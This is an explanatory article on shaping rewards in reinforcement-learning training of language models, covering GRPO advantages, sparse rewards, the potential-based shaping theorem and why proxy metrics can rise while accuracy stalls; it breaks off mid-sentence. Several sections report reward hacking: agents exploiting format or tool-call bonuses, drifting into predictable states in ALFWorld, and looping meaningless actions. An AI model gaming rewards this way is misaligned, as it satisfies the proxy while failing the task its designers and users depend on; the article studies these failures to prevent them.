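# Auxiliary shaping rewards that stop improving final task accuracy: causes, detection and remedies

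## What is a shaping reward, and why add one?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by having it attempt a task many times, scoring the attempts, and making the better-scoring behaviour more likely. In the simplest version, the score depends only on whether the attempt succeeded. Designers often add shaping rewards, which are smaller rewards for things that ought to help the system succeed, such as a correctly formatted answer or a useful search result. Shaping rewards can speed up training considerably, but they can also keep rising for thousands of attempts while the share of tasks solved stays the same.

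### A model that searches before it answers

For example, *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to answer questions using a search engine. The model receives a question and writes out its reasoning. If it lacks a fact, it writes a query between two search tags. Generation pauses, the search engine runs the query, and the training program pastes the retrieved passages into the text. The model then continues and may search again. The attempt ends when the model writes an answer between answer tags or reaches its limit on actions. If the question asks where a film's director was born, the model has to find the director's name in the first set of passages before it can search for the birthplace.

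The policy is the model itself. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore produce different attempts, and each complete attempt is called a rollout. The outcome reward is the score for the final result. Search-R1 uses exact match, which is 1 if the answer agrees with the reference answer and 0 otherwise, and gives no reward for earlier steps. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given point in the rollout onwards. Some designs shrink later rewards by a discount factor at each step, but in their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that nearly all language-model training leaves the factor at 1. In that case, if the only reward comes at the end, the return equals the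 outcome reward.

Researchers measure separately whether the model has improved, using questions kept out of training. The share it solves, scored without any shaping reward, is the final-task accuracy. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 0.8 billion parameters on one set of multi-step questions and tested every saved version on 51,713 questions from seven benchmarks, six of which were not used in training. Final-task accuracy, measured as average exact match, rose from 0.092 before training to 0.352 in the best run.

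### From scores to an update

A raw score has to become an instruction to change the model. *Proximal Policy Optimization*, or PPO, an older algorithm still in wide use, does this with a second network that estimates how well an attempt should go. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the second network. GRPO samples a group of G rollouts for the same question and judges each against the others. The advantage of rollout i, with reward r_i, is

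$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation within the group. Say the search agent answers correctly in one attempt out of five, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4. The correct rollout gets an advantage of 2 and each wrong one gets −0.5. In the basic version every token the model wrote in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, so a pointless search on the way to a correct answer becomes more likely along with the useful ones.

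The GRPO objective also contains a KL penalty, which measures how far the policy's probability distribution is from that of a fixed reference model, often the model before reinforcement learning. KL divergence is the average, over text the policy generates, of the logarithm of the policy's probability for that text divided by the reference model's. A coefficient sets the strength of the penalty, and its value varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, while *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of its reasoning models, reports using 0.001 and replacing the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps.

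Entropy measures how spread out the policy's choices are. A model that is equally likely to pick either of two queries has an entropy of about 0.69 at that point (in natural-log units), while one that picks the first query 99 times in 100 has about 0.06. As entropy falls, the rollouts in a group become more alike and the policy explores less.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example outputs by raising the probability of each token in them. Somebody has to supply the examples, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a way to score what the model produces. Many training pipelines run SFT first and reinforcement learning afterwards.

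### When every attempt fails

Now suppose all five answers are wrong. Every reward is 0, so the mean and every numerator in the formula are also 0, and the group adds nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) One rollout may have found the right director and misread the birthplace, while another never ran a search, but both get the same outcome reward. A group in which every attempt succeeds adds nothing either, though that matters less.

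This is the sparse-reward problem, and it is common. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all G attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^G. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) calculates that with a 10% success rate and 8 attempts per group, 43% of groups would fail outright. In its own training, it measured 18.34% of groups as all-zero. On MBPP, a collection of short Python programming problems, *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) found that 74% of training groups had zero advantage throughout.

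One remedy is to sample more attempts per task, so that a group is less likely to fail entirely. At a 10% success rate, every attempt fails 59% of the time in a group of 5, the size Jayadas and colleagues used, and about 0.1% of the time in a group of 64, the size in *DeepSeekMath*. But rollouts take a lot of compute, and on hard tasks even 64 may be too few. At a success rate of one in a thousand, all 64 fail 94% of the time. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the starting model gives the correct output a probability so close to zero that training may never sample it.

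A shaping reward avoids this by giving the failures different scores. In *SpeechGym*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a customer-service agent that talks to callers and uses software tools to look up or change their records. With an outcome reward alone, only 16% of groups had any usable signal. Adding +0.1 for each tool call that ran successfully and −0.1 for each that failed raised that share to 99.6%. In the paper's illustration, four failed conversations that had all scored 0 now score 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10, which the GRPO formula turns into advantages of about 1.2, −1.5, 0.5 and −0.2. The agent trained this way went from solving 24% of tasks to solving 53% on a separately built benchmark.

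In that illustration, the update pushes the model towards the conversation with more successful tool calls, even though none of the four conversations solved the caller's problem. This helps only to the extent that successful calls lead to solved problems. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards. When all outcomes in a group are equal, a bonus of 0.01 per call gives practically the same advantages as a bonus of 0.1, so a small bonus does not necessarily have a small influence.

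*RLVP* (2026) trains a bug-fixing agent with an added bonus for running tests and a penalty for destructive commands. It states that an auxiliary signal helps only to the extent that it adds variation the outcome reward lacks, and only in situations the policy can reach.

### The weighted sum and its usual terms

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general form of reward shaping as the original reward plus an added function. In language-model training the added function is usually a weighted sum:

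$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + w_1 R_1 + w_2 R_2 + \dots$$

Each R_k scores one intermediate behaviour and each weight w_k sets its price. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) has about the simplest case, 1.0 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for good formatting, so that a rollout earns 1.1, 1.0, 0.1 or 0. The common terms are these:

- Format: the output follows a required pattern, for instance with the reasoning and the answer each inside their own tags. *DeepSeek-R1* added a format reward to the accuracy reward with equal weight.
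- Tool-call validity: a call to a search engine, database or other program parses and runs, as in *SpeechGym*.
- Retrieval: the passages a search brings back contain the reference answer, or otherwise bear on it.
- Step quality: a process reward model, which is a second model trained to judge reasoning, scores each step of the solution.
- Length: the reward drops as a response runs past a set number of tokens, or rises for short answers.
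- Partial credit: a near miss earns something. *ReSearch* (2025), another search agent, scores the word overlap between its answer and the reference (the F1 score), and a coding reward may pay for the fraction of tests passed.

Partial credit is a borderline case of a shaping reward. It scores the final answer and often replaces the strict outcome reward, whereas the other terms are added to that reward. But as with the other terms, a higher score need not mean more correct answers, since an answer can overlap more with the reference and still be wrong.

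The weights determine how much reward a failed attempt can get. In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) gave a reward of 1 − λ for a correct answer and λ for correct format, with λ = 0.4 for models of 7 billion parameters. In one version, they added 0.1 for a well-formatted wrong answer if the searches had found the reference answer. A rollout that meets those conditions gets 0.5, while a correct answer in broken format gets 0.6. Unless the extra terms are a form of potential-based shaping, the policy with the highest total R need not be the one that solves the most tasks.

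The total reward is also not a reliable measure of accuracy when plotted on a chart. Jayadas and colleagues compared three rewards for the same search agent: exact match, word overlap, and word overlap with a floor of 0.1 for well-formed answers that had no overlap. Early in one set of runs, all three models had exact matches on 4.5 to 4.8% of training questions, but their average rewards were 0.045, 0.072 and 0.113, respectively. Later in those runs, the model trained with the floor had the highest peak reward of the three, 0.358, but the lowest peak rate of exact matches, 20.5%.

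Some teams add as few shaping rewards as they can. Search-R1 left out a format reward because its model already kept to the format. *DeepSeek-R1* avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had proved exploitable in large training runs. Yang and colleagues argue more generally that a sparse reward gives the policy less to exploit, since every shaping term adds another target. But a sparse reward also provides the weak signal already described, so the choice depends heavily on how often the starting model succeeds unaided.

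A designer may also accept lower accuracy in exchange for another benefit. *DeepSeek-R1* rewarded the proportion of the reasoning written in the intended language, after earlier models had mixed English and Chinese. A comparison without this term showed that it slightly reduced performance, but the team kept it because people could read the result. Flat accuracy under a reward like that is a known trade-off and hardly a fault in the training.

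### Overfitting, over-optimisation and reward hacking

Researchers use several names, often interchangeably, for training failures in this area. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists reward gaming, reward overoptimisation and specification gaming among the near-synonyms of reward hacking. The distinctions matter because a remedy for one problem may do nothing for another.

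When the search agent overfits, its exact-match score rises on its training questions but stalls or falls on held-out ones, perhaps because the model has memorised answers. Training on more varied questions is a natural remedy.

Over-optimisation involves two measures, the proxy and the true goal. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an introductory book on training language models, uses this to distinguish it from overfitting. The model does get better at the proxy, even on new examples, but those gains no longer improve its performance on the true goal. In the running example, the agent finds relevant passages more often on new questions but answers no more of them correctly. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it. For example, format compliance may go along with good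 answers in an untrained model but stop doing so once training rewards it directly.

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) defines reward hacking as any behaviour that raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. A slightly wider definition is more useful for plateaus, where accuracy may stay flat rather than fall. It covers any behaviour that raises the reward in a way that does not achieve what the designer wanted. An agent is hacking if it skips its searches and puts a guess inside perfect tags to collect the format reward. An agent that has learned to find better passages but cannot combine them into an answer is not hacking, even though its proxy reward rises while accuracy stays flat.

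"Overfitting to the shaping reward" here means over-optimisation, where the shaping reward, or the behaviour it rewards, keeps improving while final-task accuracy stays flat or falls. Hacking may or may not be the cause. Jin and colleagues use a version of the phrase in their study of reward terms for search agents, warning that too large a format weight "may cause overfitting to format reward". The phrase is slightly misleading because it does not refer to memorising training questions. An agent with this problem would typically still format its tags perfectly on new questions but get the answers wrong.

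## When is a shaping reward guaranteed not to change the best policy?

After a shaping reward is added, the policy that earns the most reward may do badly at the task, however well the training works. Researchers encountered this problem in the 1990s with agents far simpler than language models. A theorem from 1999 identifies a form of shaping reward that avoids it in every task.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

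Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. In a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they report that the agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned a reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

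Rewarding a soccer robot for every touch of the ball can cause the same problem, because enough touches outweigh a goal. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed that some well-known bugs in reward shaping arise because the added reward lacks a particular mathematical form.

In an example adapted from Klassen's lecture, a rider starts at position 1 and can move forward through positions 2, 3 and 4 to a goal, or back one position at a time. Each step gives a reward of −1, except the step into the goal, which gives 100. The best plan is to ride straight to the goal, for a total reward of −3 + 100 = 97.

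Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each forward step between positions. Stepping back from 4 to 3 and forward again now gives a reward of −1 + 2 = 1, so every detour increases the total. With no time limit, the rider maximizes reward by repeating detours forever and never arriving.

Now suppose the designer gives each position a number called its potential, which is 0, 3, 6 and 9 for positions 1 to 4 and 0 for the goal. Each step's bonus is the potential of the new position minus that of the old one. A forward step still earns a bonus of 3, but a backward step loses an extra 3, so a detour loses 2, as it did without any bonus. The last step earns 100 − 9 = 91.

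| Route | Task reward alone | With +3 per forward step | With the potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 97 |
| One detour, then the goal | 95 | 107 | 95 |
| Ten detours, then the goal | 77 | 116 | 77 |

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem is about Markov decision processes, the standard model of a reinforcement-learning task. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward and moves to a new state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The designer picks any function Φ that gives each state a number, and defines the shaping reward as

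$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng and colleagues proved that adding F to the task's own reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. This holds even if Φ is a poor guide to the task. For example, a potential that rises as the rider moves away from the goal does not change the best policy, though it may well slow learning.

For an attempt that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, the shaping rewards add up to

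$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The discounted sum of shaping rewards telescopes because step t adds γ^(t+1)Φ(s_(t+1)) and the next step subtracts the same quantity, leaving only the first and last terms. If the potential of the last state is zero, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which the agent's actions can't affect. Shaping therefore changes every policy's expected return by the same constant. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which trains a controller for the software around a frozen language model, states the result in this form for tasks of limited length.

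A constant shift preserves the order of all policies from best to worst, which is slightly stronger than the theorem's guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Klassen notes a similar consequence, that near-optimal policies for the shaped task are near-optimal for the original.

The lecture also gives a method for choosing Φ. If Φ(s) equalled the best return achievable from s, the shaped task would have an optimal value of zero everywhere and would be easy to learn. Designers don't know that function in advance, so they approximate it. In a grid where each move succeeds 80% of the time and gives a reward of −1, a reasonable estimate is −(distance to the goal)/0.8. When the agent has to collect flags in order, the number of flags still missing gives a similar estimate.

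Ng and colleagues also showed that the potential-based form is necessary if the designer assumes nothing further about the task. For any other added reward, there is some task in which it makes a worse policy optimal, but it may leave the best policy unchanged in the designer's own task.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a single fixed environment. Potential-based shaping is only part of that set. For instance, a designer who already knew the best moves could penalise every other move. The best policies would incur no penalties and so stay best. Adding a bonus for the best moves, however, can change the best policy. The forward steps in the table are the best moves, and rewarding them made the detours worth taking.

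### Conditions that are easy to miss

The proof requires the potential to be zero in every state where an attempt ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which breaking this condition changes the best policy. An agent starts in a state with zero potential and can step into one of two final states. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the best policy under shaping is to enter the first state whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

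Setting the final potential to zero works because the last shaping reward then subtracts whatever potential the agent has accumulated. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the final step, but that fails because the same difference in potential can occur one step earlier.

A time limit counts as an ending too. If time runs out when the rider is at position 4, the designer has to deduct the 9 points earned on the way. If another attempt passes through position 4 and continues, the position keeps its ordinary potential.

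To let designers favour particular actions, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the potential to state-action pairs, with F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a). Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that this shaping lowers the learned value of each action by that action's own potential, so the agent has to add the potential back before it chooses. For example, if two actions are truly worth 5 and 3 and their potentials are 4 and 0, the agent learns values of 1 and 3 and picks the wrong action unless it makes this correction.

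Potentials may also change during training. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the guarantee still holds if F = γΦ_(t+1)(s′) − Φ_t(s), where each state's potential is evaluated at the time the agent enters it. The sum telescopes as before because the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the same one added when it entered. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving its potential throughout training. The result does not cover time-varying bonuses that lack this form.

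Designers often have advice, such as "moving right is good", but no potential function. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed learning a potential whose differences would reproduce the advice. They argued that the agent could ignore the correction for action-dependent potentials if the potential started at zero. Five years later, Behboudian and colleagues showed that this was wrong, because the correction depends on the current potential rather than the initial one, and the current potential is no longer zero once learning has begun.

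They confirmed this on a two-by-two grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and an adviser who rewarded the agent for moving away from it. The published method never settled on the shortest route, and more exploration did not help. Adding the current potential back restored the optimal policy, but the corrected method learned more slowly than an agent without advice, even when the advice was good.

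Their alternative, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns the value of each action from the task reward, learns a separate value from the advice, and chooses actions by a weighted combination of the two. The weight on the advice starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after each episode until it reaches zero, after which the agent uses only the values learned from the task reward. PIES found the optimal route despite the bad adviser, and with good advice it learned faster than the unadvised agent on a larger grid and on a pole-balancing task.

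However, the speed of the fade was tuned. On the small grid, the best results came from fading out bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50, but a designer rarely knows beforehand whether the advice is good or bad. Some language-model training also fades out its shaping terms.

### What the theorem means for language models

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything in the rollout so far, including any search results, and the action is the next token. The potential must be zero at the end of the rollout, whether the model finished its answer or hit a limit.

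Few of the usual shaping terms meet that condition. If a wrong answer in the correct format keeps a format bonus of 0.1, the final state has a potential of 0.1 and the guarantee no longer holds. It also fails for the tool-call bonus in *SpeechGym*, which the agent kept whether or not it solved the caller's problem. To make such a bonus potential-based, the designer would have to add it during the rollout and subtract it at the end, for both successes and failures.

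*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions written by language models, notes that giving a milestone bonus only once stops the agent from collecting it repeatedly but can still change which attempts score higher. Bonuses for every step are worse because they can favour longer attempts.

A format bonus need not change the best policy, because a model that always answers correctly in perfect format gets the highest possible total with or without it. But the bonus can change how imperfect policies rank. Suppose a rollout earns 1 for a correct answer and 0.3 for a valid tool call, whether or not the answer is correct. A policy that always makes the call and is right 40% of the time averages 0.7. One that makes the call half the time and is right 50% of the time averages only 0.65, so the bonus ranks the less accurate policy higher.

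*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) applies the theorem to a reward that does not meet its conditions. It trains a second model to score the quality of reasoning and uses that score in the reward only when the answer is correct. A wrong answer gets 0, and a correct one gets between 0.8 and 1 depending on the score. The paper presents this as potential-based shaping and claims that it preserves the set of optimal policies. But the theorem requires the final potential to be zero, and in the paper's derivation it is not, because the bonus telescopes to the score of the finished answer.

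The set of best policies does change. Two correct answers used to tie at 1, but now the one with the better-scored reasoning earns more. The design ensures only that, on any single prompt, every correct answer earns more than every wrong one. This guarantee comes from gating, not from the theorem, and it does not extend to policies that are only sometimes right. A policy that is right 90% of the time with an average reasoning score of 0.9 earns 0.88, while one that is right 95% of the time with an average score of 0.4 earns 0.84. In practice, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with this reward averaged 46.0% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.0% when only correctness was rewarded.

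### Why a valid potential cancels out in GRPO

A designer might respond by building a proper potential and adding it to GRPO. In the usual set-up this has no effect at all.

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives GRPO from the general policy-gradient method by giving reward only at the end of the rollout, with γ = 1, and using the group's average reward as the baseline. Each rollout therefore enters the update as a single number. If the potential Φ is zero at the end of the rollout, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the prompt, which all rollouts in the group share. Shaping therefore shifts each rollout's total reward and the group mean by the same amount and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so the advantages don't change.

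Suppose the prompt for the earlier group with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 has a potential of 0.3. The shaped rewards are 0.7, −0.3, −0.3, −0.3, −0.3. Their mean is −0.1 and their standard deviation is still 0.4, so the advantages are still 2 and −0.5. If all five rollouts fail, they all score −0.3 and the group still contributes nothing.

The main reason to add a shaping reward in GRPO is to tell failed rollouts apart, but a valid potential cannot do that when each rollout gets one total score. If a shaping reward does change the updates in this set-up, the theorem therefore does not guarantee that it leaves the best policy unchanged.

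The potential can matter if the algorithm updates each token using only the rewards that come after it. The later shaping rewards then add up to −Φ(s_t), where s_t is the state just before the token, so the token's credit is the outcome minus the potential at that point. If Φ estimates the chance of success, a correct answer gives the next token a credit of 0.2 from a state rated 0.8, and 0.9 from a state rated 0.1. When the search agent found the right director and then misread the birthplace, most of the negative credit would go to the tokens after it found the director, when success looked likely. Subtracting the potential does not change the direction of the update on average over many rollouts, because the amount subtracted is the same whichever token the model picks, but a good estimate makes the update less noisy.

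In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on mathematics problems. They cut each solution into six segments and had the model finish it four times from each cut. They used the share of correct completions to estimate the chance of success at that point, and credited each segment with the change in that estimate. They centred the credits to sum to zero within each solution and added them to the ordinary GRPO advantage. This is not strict potential-based shaping, because a segment's credit leaves out what follows it, but it redistributes credit within a rollout without changing the total.

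In experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO with the outcome reward alone gained 5.6 percentage points of accuracy in 32 updates. Adding the step credits at low weight gave a result within 3 points of that. At a weight of 5, accuracy ended 12.4 points below that of the outcome-only runs. Singh and colleagues checked the credits against separate samples and found that they still pointed in the right direction, so a misleading signal does not explain the loss. Entropy and the distance from the starting model both rose sharply, which fits over-optimisation, but the researchers do not claim to have established the cause.

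The step credits did better under a second training recipe, leading by 1.5 points after equal numbers of updates. But the extra completions used 91% of all generated tokens, and for the same number of tokens plain GRPO finished 14.3 points ahead. Singh and colleagues also tried a set of hard problems where about 89% of groups had identical outcomes, which is where step credits ought to help most. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points on average with step credits and rose by 2.6 without them, although three runs of each are too few to be conclusive.

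### The best policy and the one that training reaches

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, separates the question of whether a shaped task's solution also solves the original task from the question of whether the shaped task is easier to solve. The theorem answers the first question, but there is much less theory on the second.

A potential can greatly change the course of learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for agents that learn a value for each action, adding potential-based rewards produces the same updates as using the potential as the initial guess for those values. The effect of this guess disappears with unlimited experience, but it may persist through a run of a few hundred updates, and a poor guess can leave the agent worse off than it would be without shaping.

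Language-model training almost never reaches an optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues note this as a limit of their analysis and suggest that when an algorithm may not find the optimum, it may be wise to preserve the ranking of all policies, not just which one is best. Potential-based shaping does preserve that ranking, but training can still stall before it reaches the best policy. If accuracy flattens under a valid potential, the designer can rule out a changed objective and look at exploration, noisy credit assignment or the limits of the model. With a bonus that isn't potential-based, a changed objective remains a possible cause, even if the policy with the highest total reward would solve every task.

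## Why can an intermediate metric rise while final accuracy stands still?

Five mechanisms can make the rewarded behaviour more common without improving final accuracy. They affect the training curves differently, and several may occur in the same run.

### Wrong answers can earn the bonus

Putting an answer between the required tags is easier than answering correctly. Suppose a search agent earns 1 for a correct answer and a separate 0.1 for correct format, even if the answer is wrong, and GRPO samples four rollouts per question. If all four answers are wrong and two are well formatted, the rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. The update from this group therefore teaches only format.

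| Group of four rollouts | Bonus | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong, two formatted | 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| All wrong, two formatted | 0.01 | 0.01, 0.01, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| One correct but unformatted, two wrong but formatted, one neither | 0.1 | 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 1.72, −0.49, −0.49, −0.74 |
| One correct but unformatted, two wrong but formatted, one neither | 0.01 | 1, 0.01, 0.01, 0 | 1.73, −0.57, −0.57, −0.59 |
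| All wrong, all formatted | 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

As with the tool-call bonus in *SpeechGym*, the weight of the bonus makes no difference when every answer in the group is wrong. It matters once a group contains a correct answer. The correct rollout then gets by far the largest advantage despite its broken format, and the smaller bonus narrows the gap between formatted and unformatted wrong answers from 0.25 to 0.02. Gwak and Ritter (2026) note in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* that the weight of their bonus for certain reasoning patterns also roughly cancels when all the answers in a group agree. A small weight therefore limits the bonus only in groups that mix right and wrong answers, and on hard tasks many groups contain no right answer.

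*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) describes an extreme case of this in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Agents earned a reward of 10 for completing a task and, at each step, 0.1 times the change in how accurately they predicted their next observation. Over a whole attempt, the prediction rewards add up to at most 0.1. They resemble potential-based shaping, but the potential depends on the agent's own predictions, so the policy-invariance theorem does not apply. Wang's training code also normalised the rewards of individual steps instead of whole attempts, so step-to-step changes in accuracy could produce advantages as large as 9.

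The 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate reached 34.4% at step 25 and fell to zero by step 85, while its prediction accuracy rose to 100%. The agent had drifted into familiar, predictable situations and stayed there until it used up its 50 steps. As successes became rarer, more groups failed entirely, and the pressure to be predictable grew. Weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all ended with a success rate of 0 or 1%.

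Wang then changed one thing at a time. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation gave a final success rate of 51.6%, close to the 49.5% of an agent with no prediction reward. Keeping the division but discarding the all-fail groups gave 39.6%. A random bonus with the same variance, which the agent could not influence, gave 23.4%, so amplified noise lowers success even when there is nothing to exploit. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) likewise found that dropping the division helped when rewards were dense and noisy, and made little difference when they were sparse and exact. Lambert points out, however, that dropping the division gives less weight to questions with only a few correct attempts, which may be the most instructive.

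Rewarding actions even when the final answer is wrong can also encourage pointless actions. *FrameThinker* (2025) trains a model to answer questions about long videos by choosing which frames to look at. When every action earned a bonus regardless of the final answer, the model sometimes repeated the same simple action in a loop, and its reasoning turned into meaningless, repetitive text. Restricting the bonus to rollouts with a correct answer stopped this.

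If this mechanism is causing a plateau, the rewarded behaviour becomes more common in wrong rollouts and the total reward rises, while the share of groups with no successes stays high or grows. In one of Wang's collapsed runs, that share reached 100% and stayed there.

### The rewarded step may not be the bottleneck

A search agent may find the right passages more often and still be unable to use them. Let r be the share of rollouts that find the necessary passage, c the chance of a correct answer with it, and g the chance without it. Accuracy is then

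$$\text{accuracy} = r\,c + (1 - r)\,g$$

If c is 25% and g is 20%, raising r from 50% to 90% lifts accuracy from 22.5% to only 24.5%, a gain that would be hard to detect with a few hundred test questions. If c were 80%, the same increase in r would lift accuracy from 50% to 74%. The gain can be smaller than the formula suggests if the newly found passages belong to harder questions, because c then falls as r rises.

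Whether format is a bottleneck depends on the model and the task. It was one in *Agent World Model* (2026), which trained tool-using agents in synthetic environments. Without a reward for correct format at each step, the format error rate was still above 20% after 50 updates, and the agents' task completion levelled off below 40%. With the reward, format errors soon became rare, the agents completed more tasks, and the average rollout took about 27% less time.

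By contrast, the ability to predict the next observation does not seem to have limited the success of Wang's agents. In the runs without division by the standard deviation, agents ended at 51.6% with the prediction reward and 52.6% without it. This result could have other explanations.

In this kind of plateau, the intermediate metric improves while overall accuracy barely moves, and accuracy among the rollouts where the rewarded step succeeded stays about the same. Nothing inherent in this pattern causes accuracy to decline later.

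### The bonus can stop carrying information

Once every rollout in a group is wrong but well formatted, all the rewards are 0.1 and all the advantages are zero, as in the last row of the table. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) proves more generally that when an auxiliary reward has become constant, the GRPO advantages are the same as with the outcome reward alone. The reward signal is then sparse again, so if the policy still rarely solves the task, most groups produce no update and the accuracy curve flattens.

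This is clearest in the share of groups with identical rewards, which drops when the bonus starts to give failed rollouts different rewards, then climbs again as the rewarded behaviour becomes universal. The total reward also flattens. It would keep rising if wrong answers were still receiving more bonuses.

The format bonus keeps its influence until nearly every rollout earns it. Suppose a group of eight rollouts all have the same outcome, and seven are well formatted. The badly formatted one gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get 0.38 each, whatever the size of the bonus. At 95% compliance, about a third of groups of eight contain at least one format error. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns that a nearly saturated reward can therefore keep a substantial influence while a harder objective still has much room to improve.

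If all eight answers are correct, the same arithmetic would give a correct answer with a missing tag an advantage of −2.65. *GDEPO* (2026) notes more generally that auxiliary rewards can give a correct rollout a negative advantage. Late in training, the update may therefore make correct solutions less likely in order to fix the last few format errors.

### A proxy can lose its correlation with success

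Rollouts with more searches may be more likely to end in a correct answer under the starting policy, but this may no longer be true after training has rewarded searching. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under some base policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it gets a lower true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic example, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes under typical human driving, but a policy optimised for speed produces longer commutes than the human drivers do.

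Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use a stricter definition that needs no base policy. Two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected returns under the two rewards. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room equally. If the robot earns rewards for the attic and the bedroom only, a higher reward never means a worse result for the owner. If it earns a reward for the attic alone, it does better by cleaning the attic than by cleaning both other rooms, and the pair is hackable.

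By this definition, almost every imperfect proxy is hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The argument is short if a policy can choose at random between two others at the start of each attempt. Take a policy that is best under both rewards and another that is worst under both, and mix them in every possible proportion. Any other policy ties with one mixture under the first reward and with one under the second. If those mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them beats the policy under one reward and loses to it under the other, so the rewards are hackable.

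Potential-based shaping passes this test because it preserves the whole ranking. The tool-call bonus fails because it placed a policy with 40% accuracy above one with 50%. But the definition is strict, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked, since training may never reach the policies that exploit it.

### Why accuracy can rise before it falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) explains geometrically how the correlation breaks down. It represents a policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. These frequencies form a point in a high-dimensional space, and the policy's expected return is the dot product of that point with the list of rewards. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never act at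 random.

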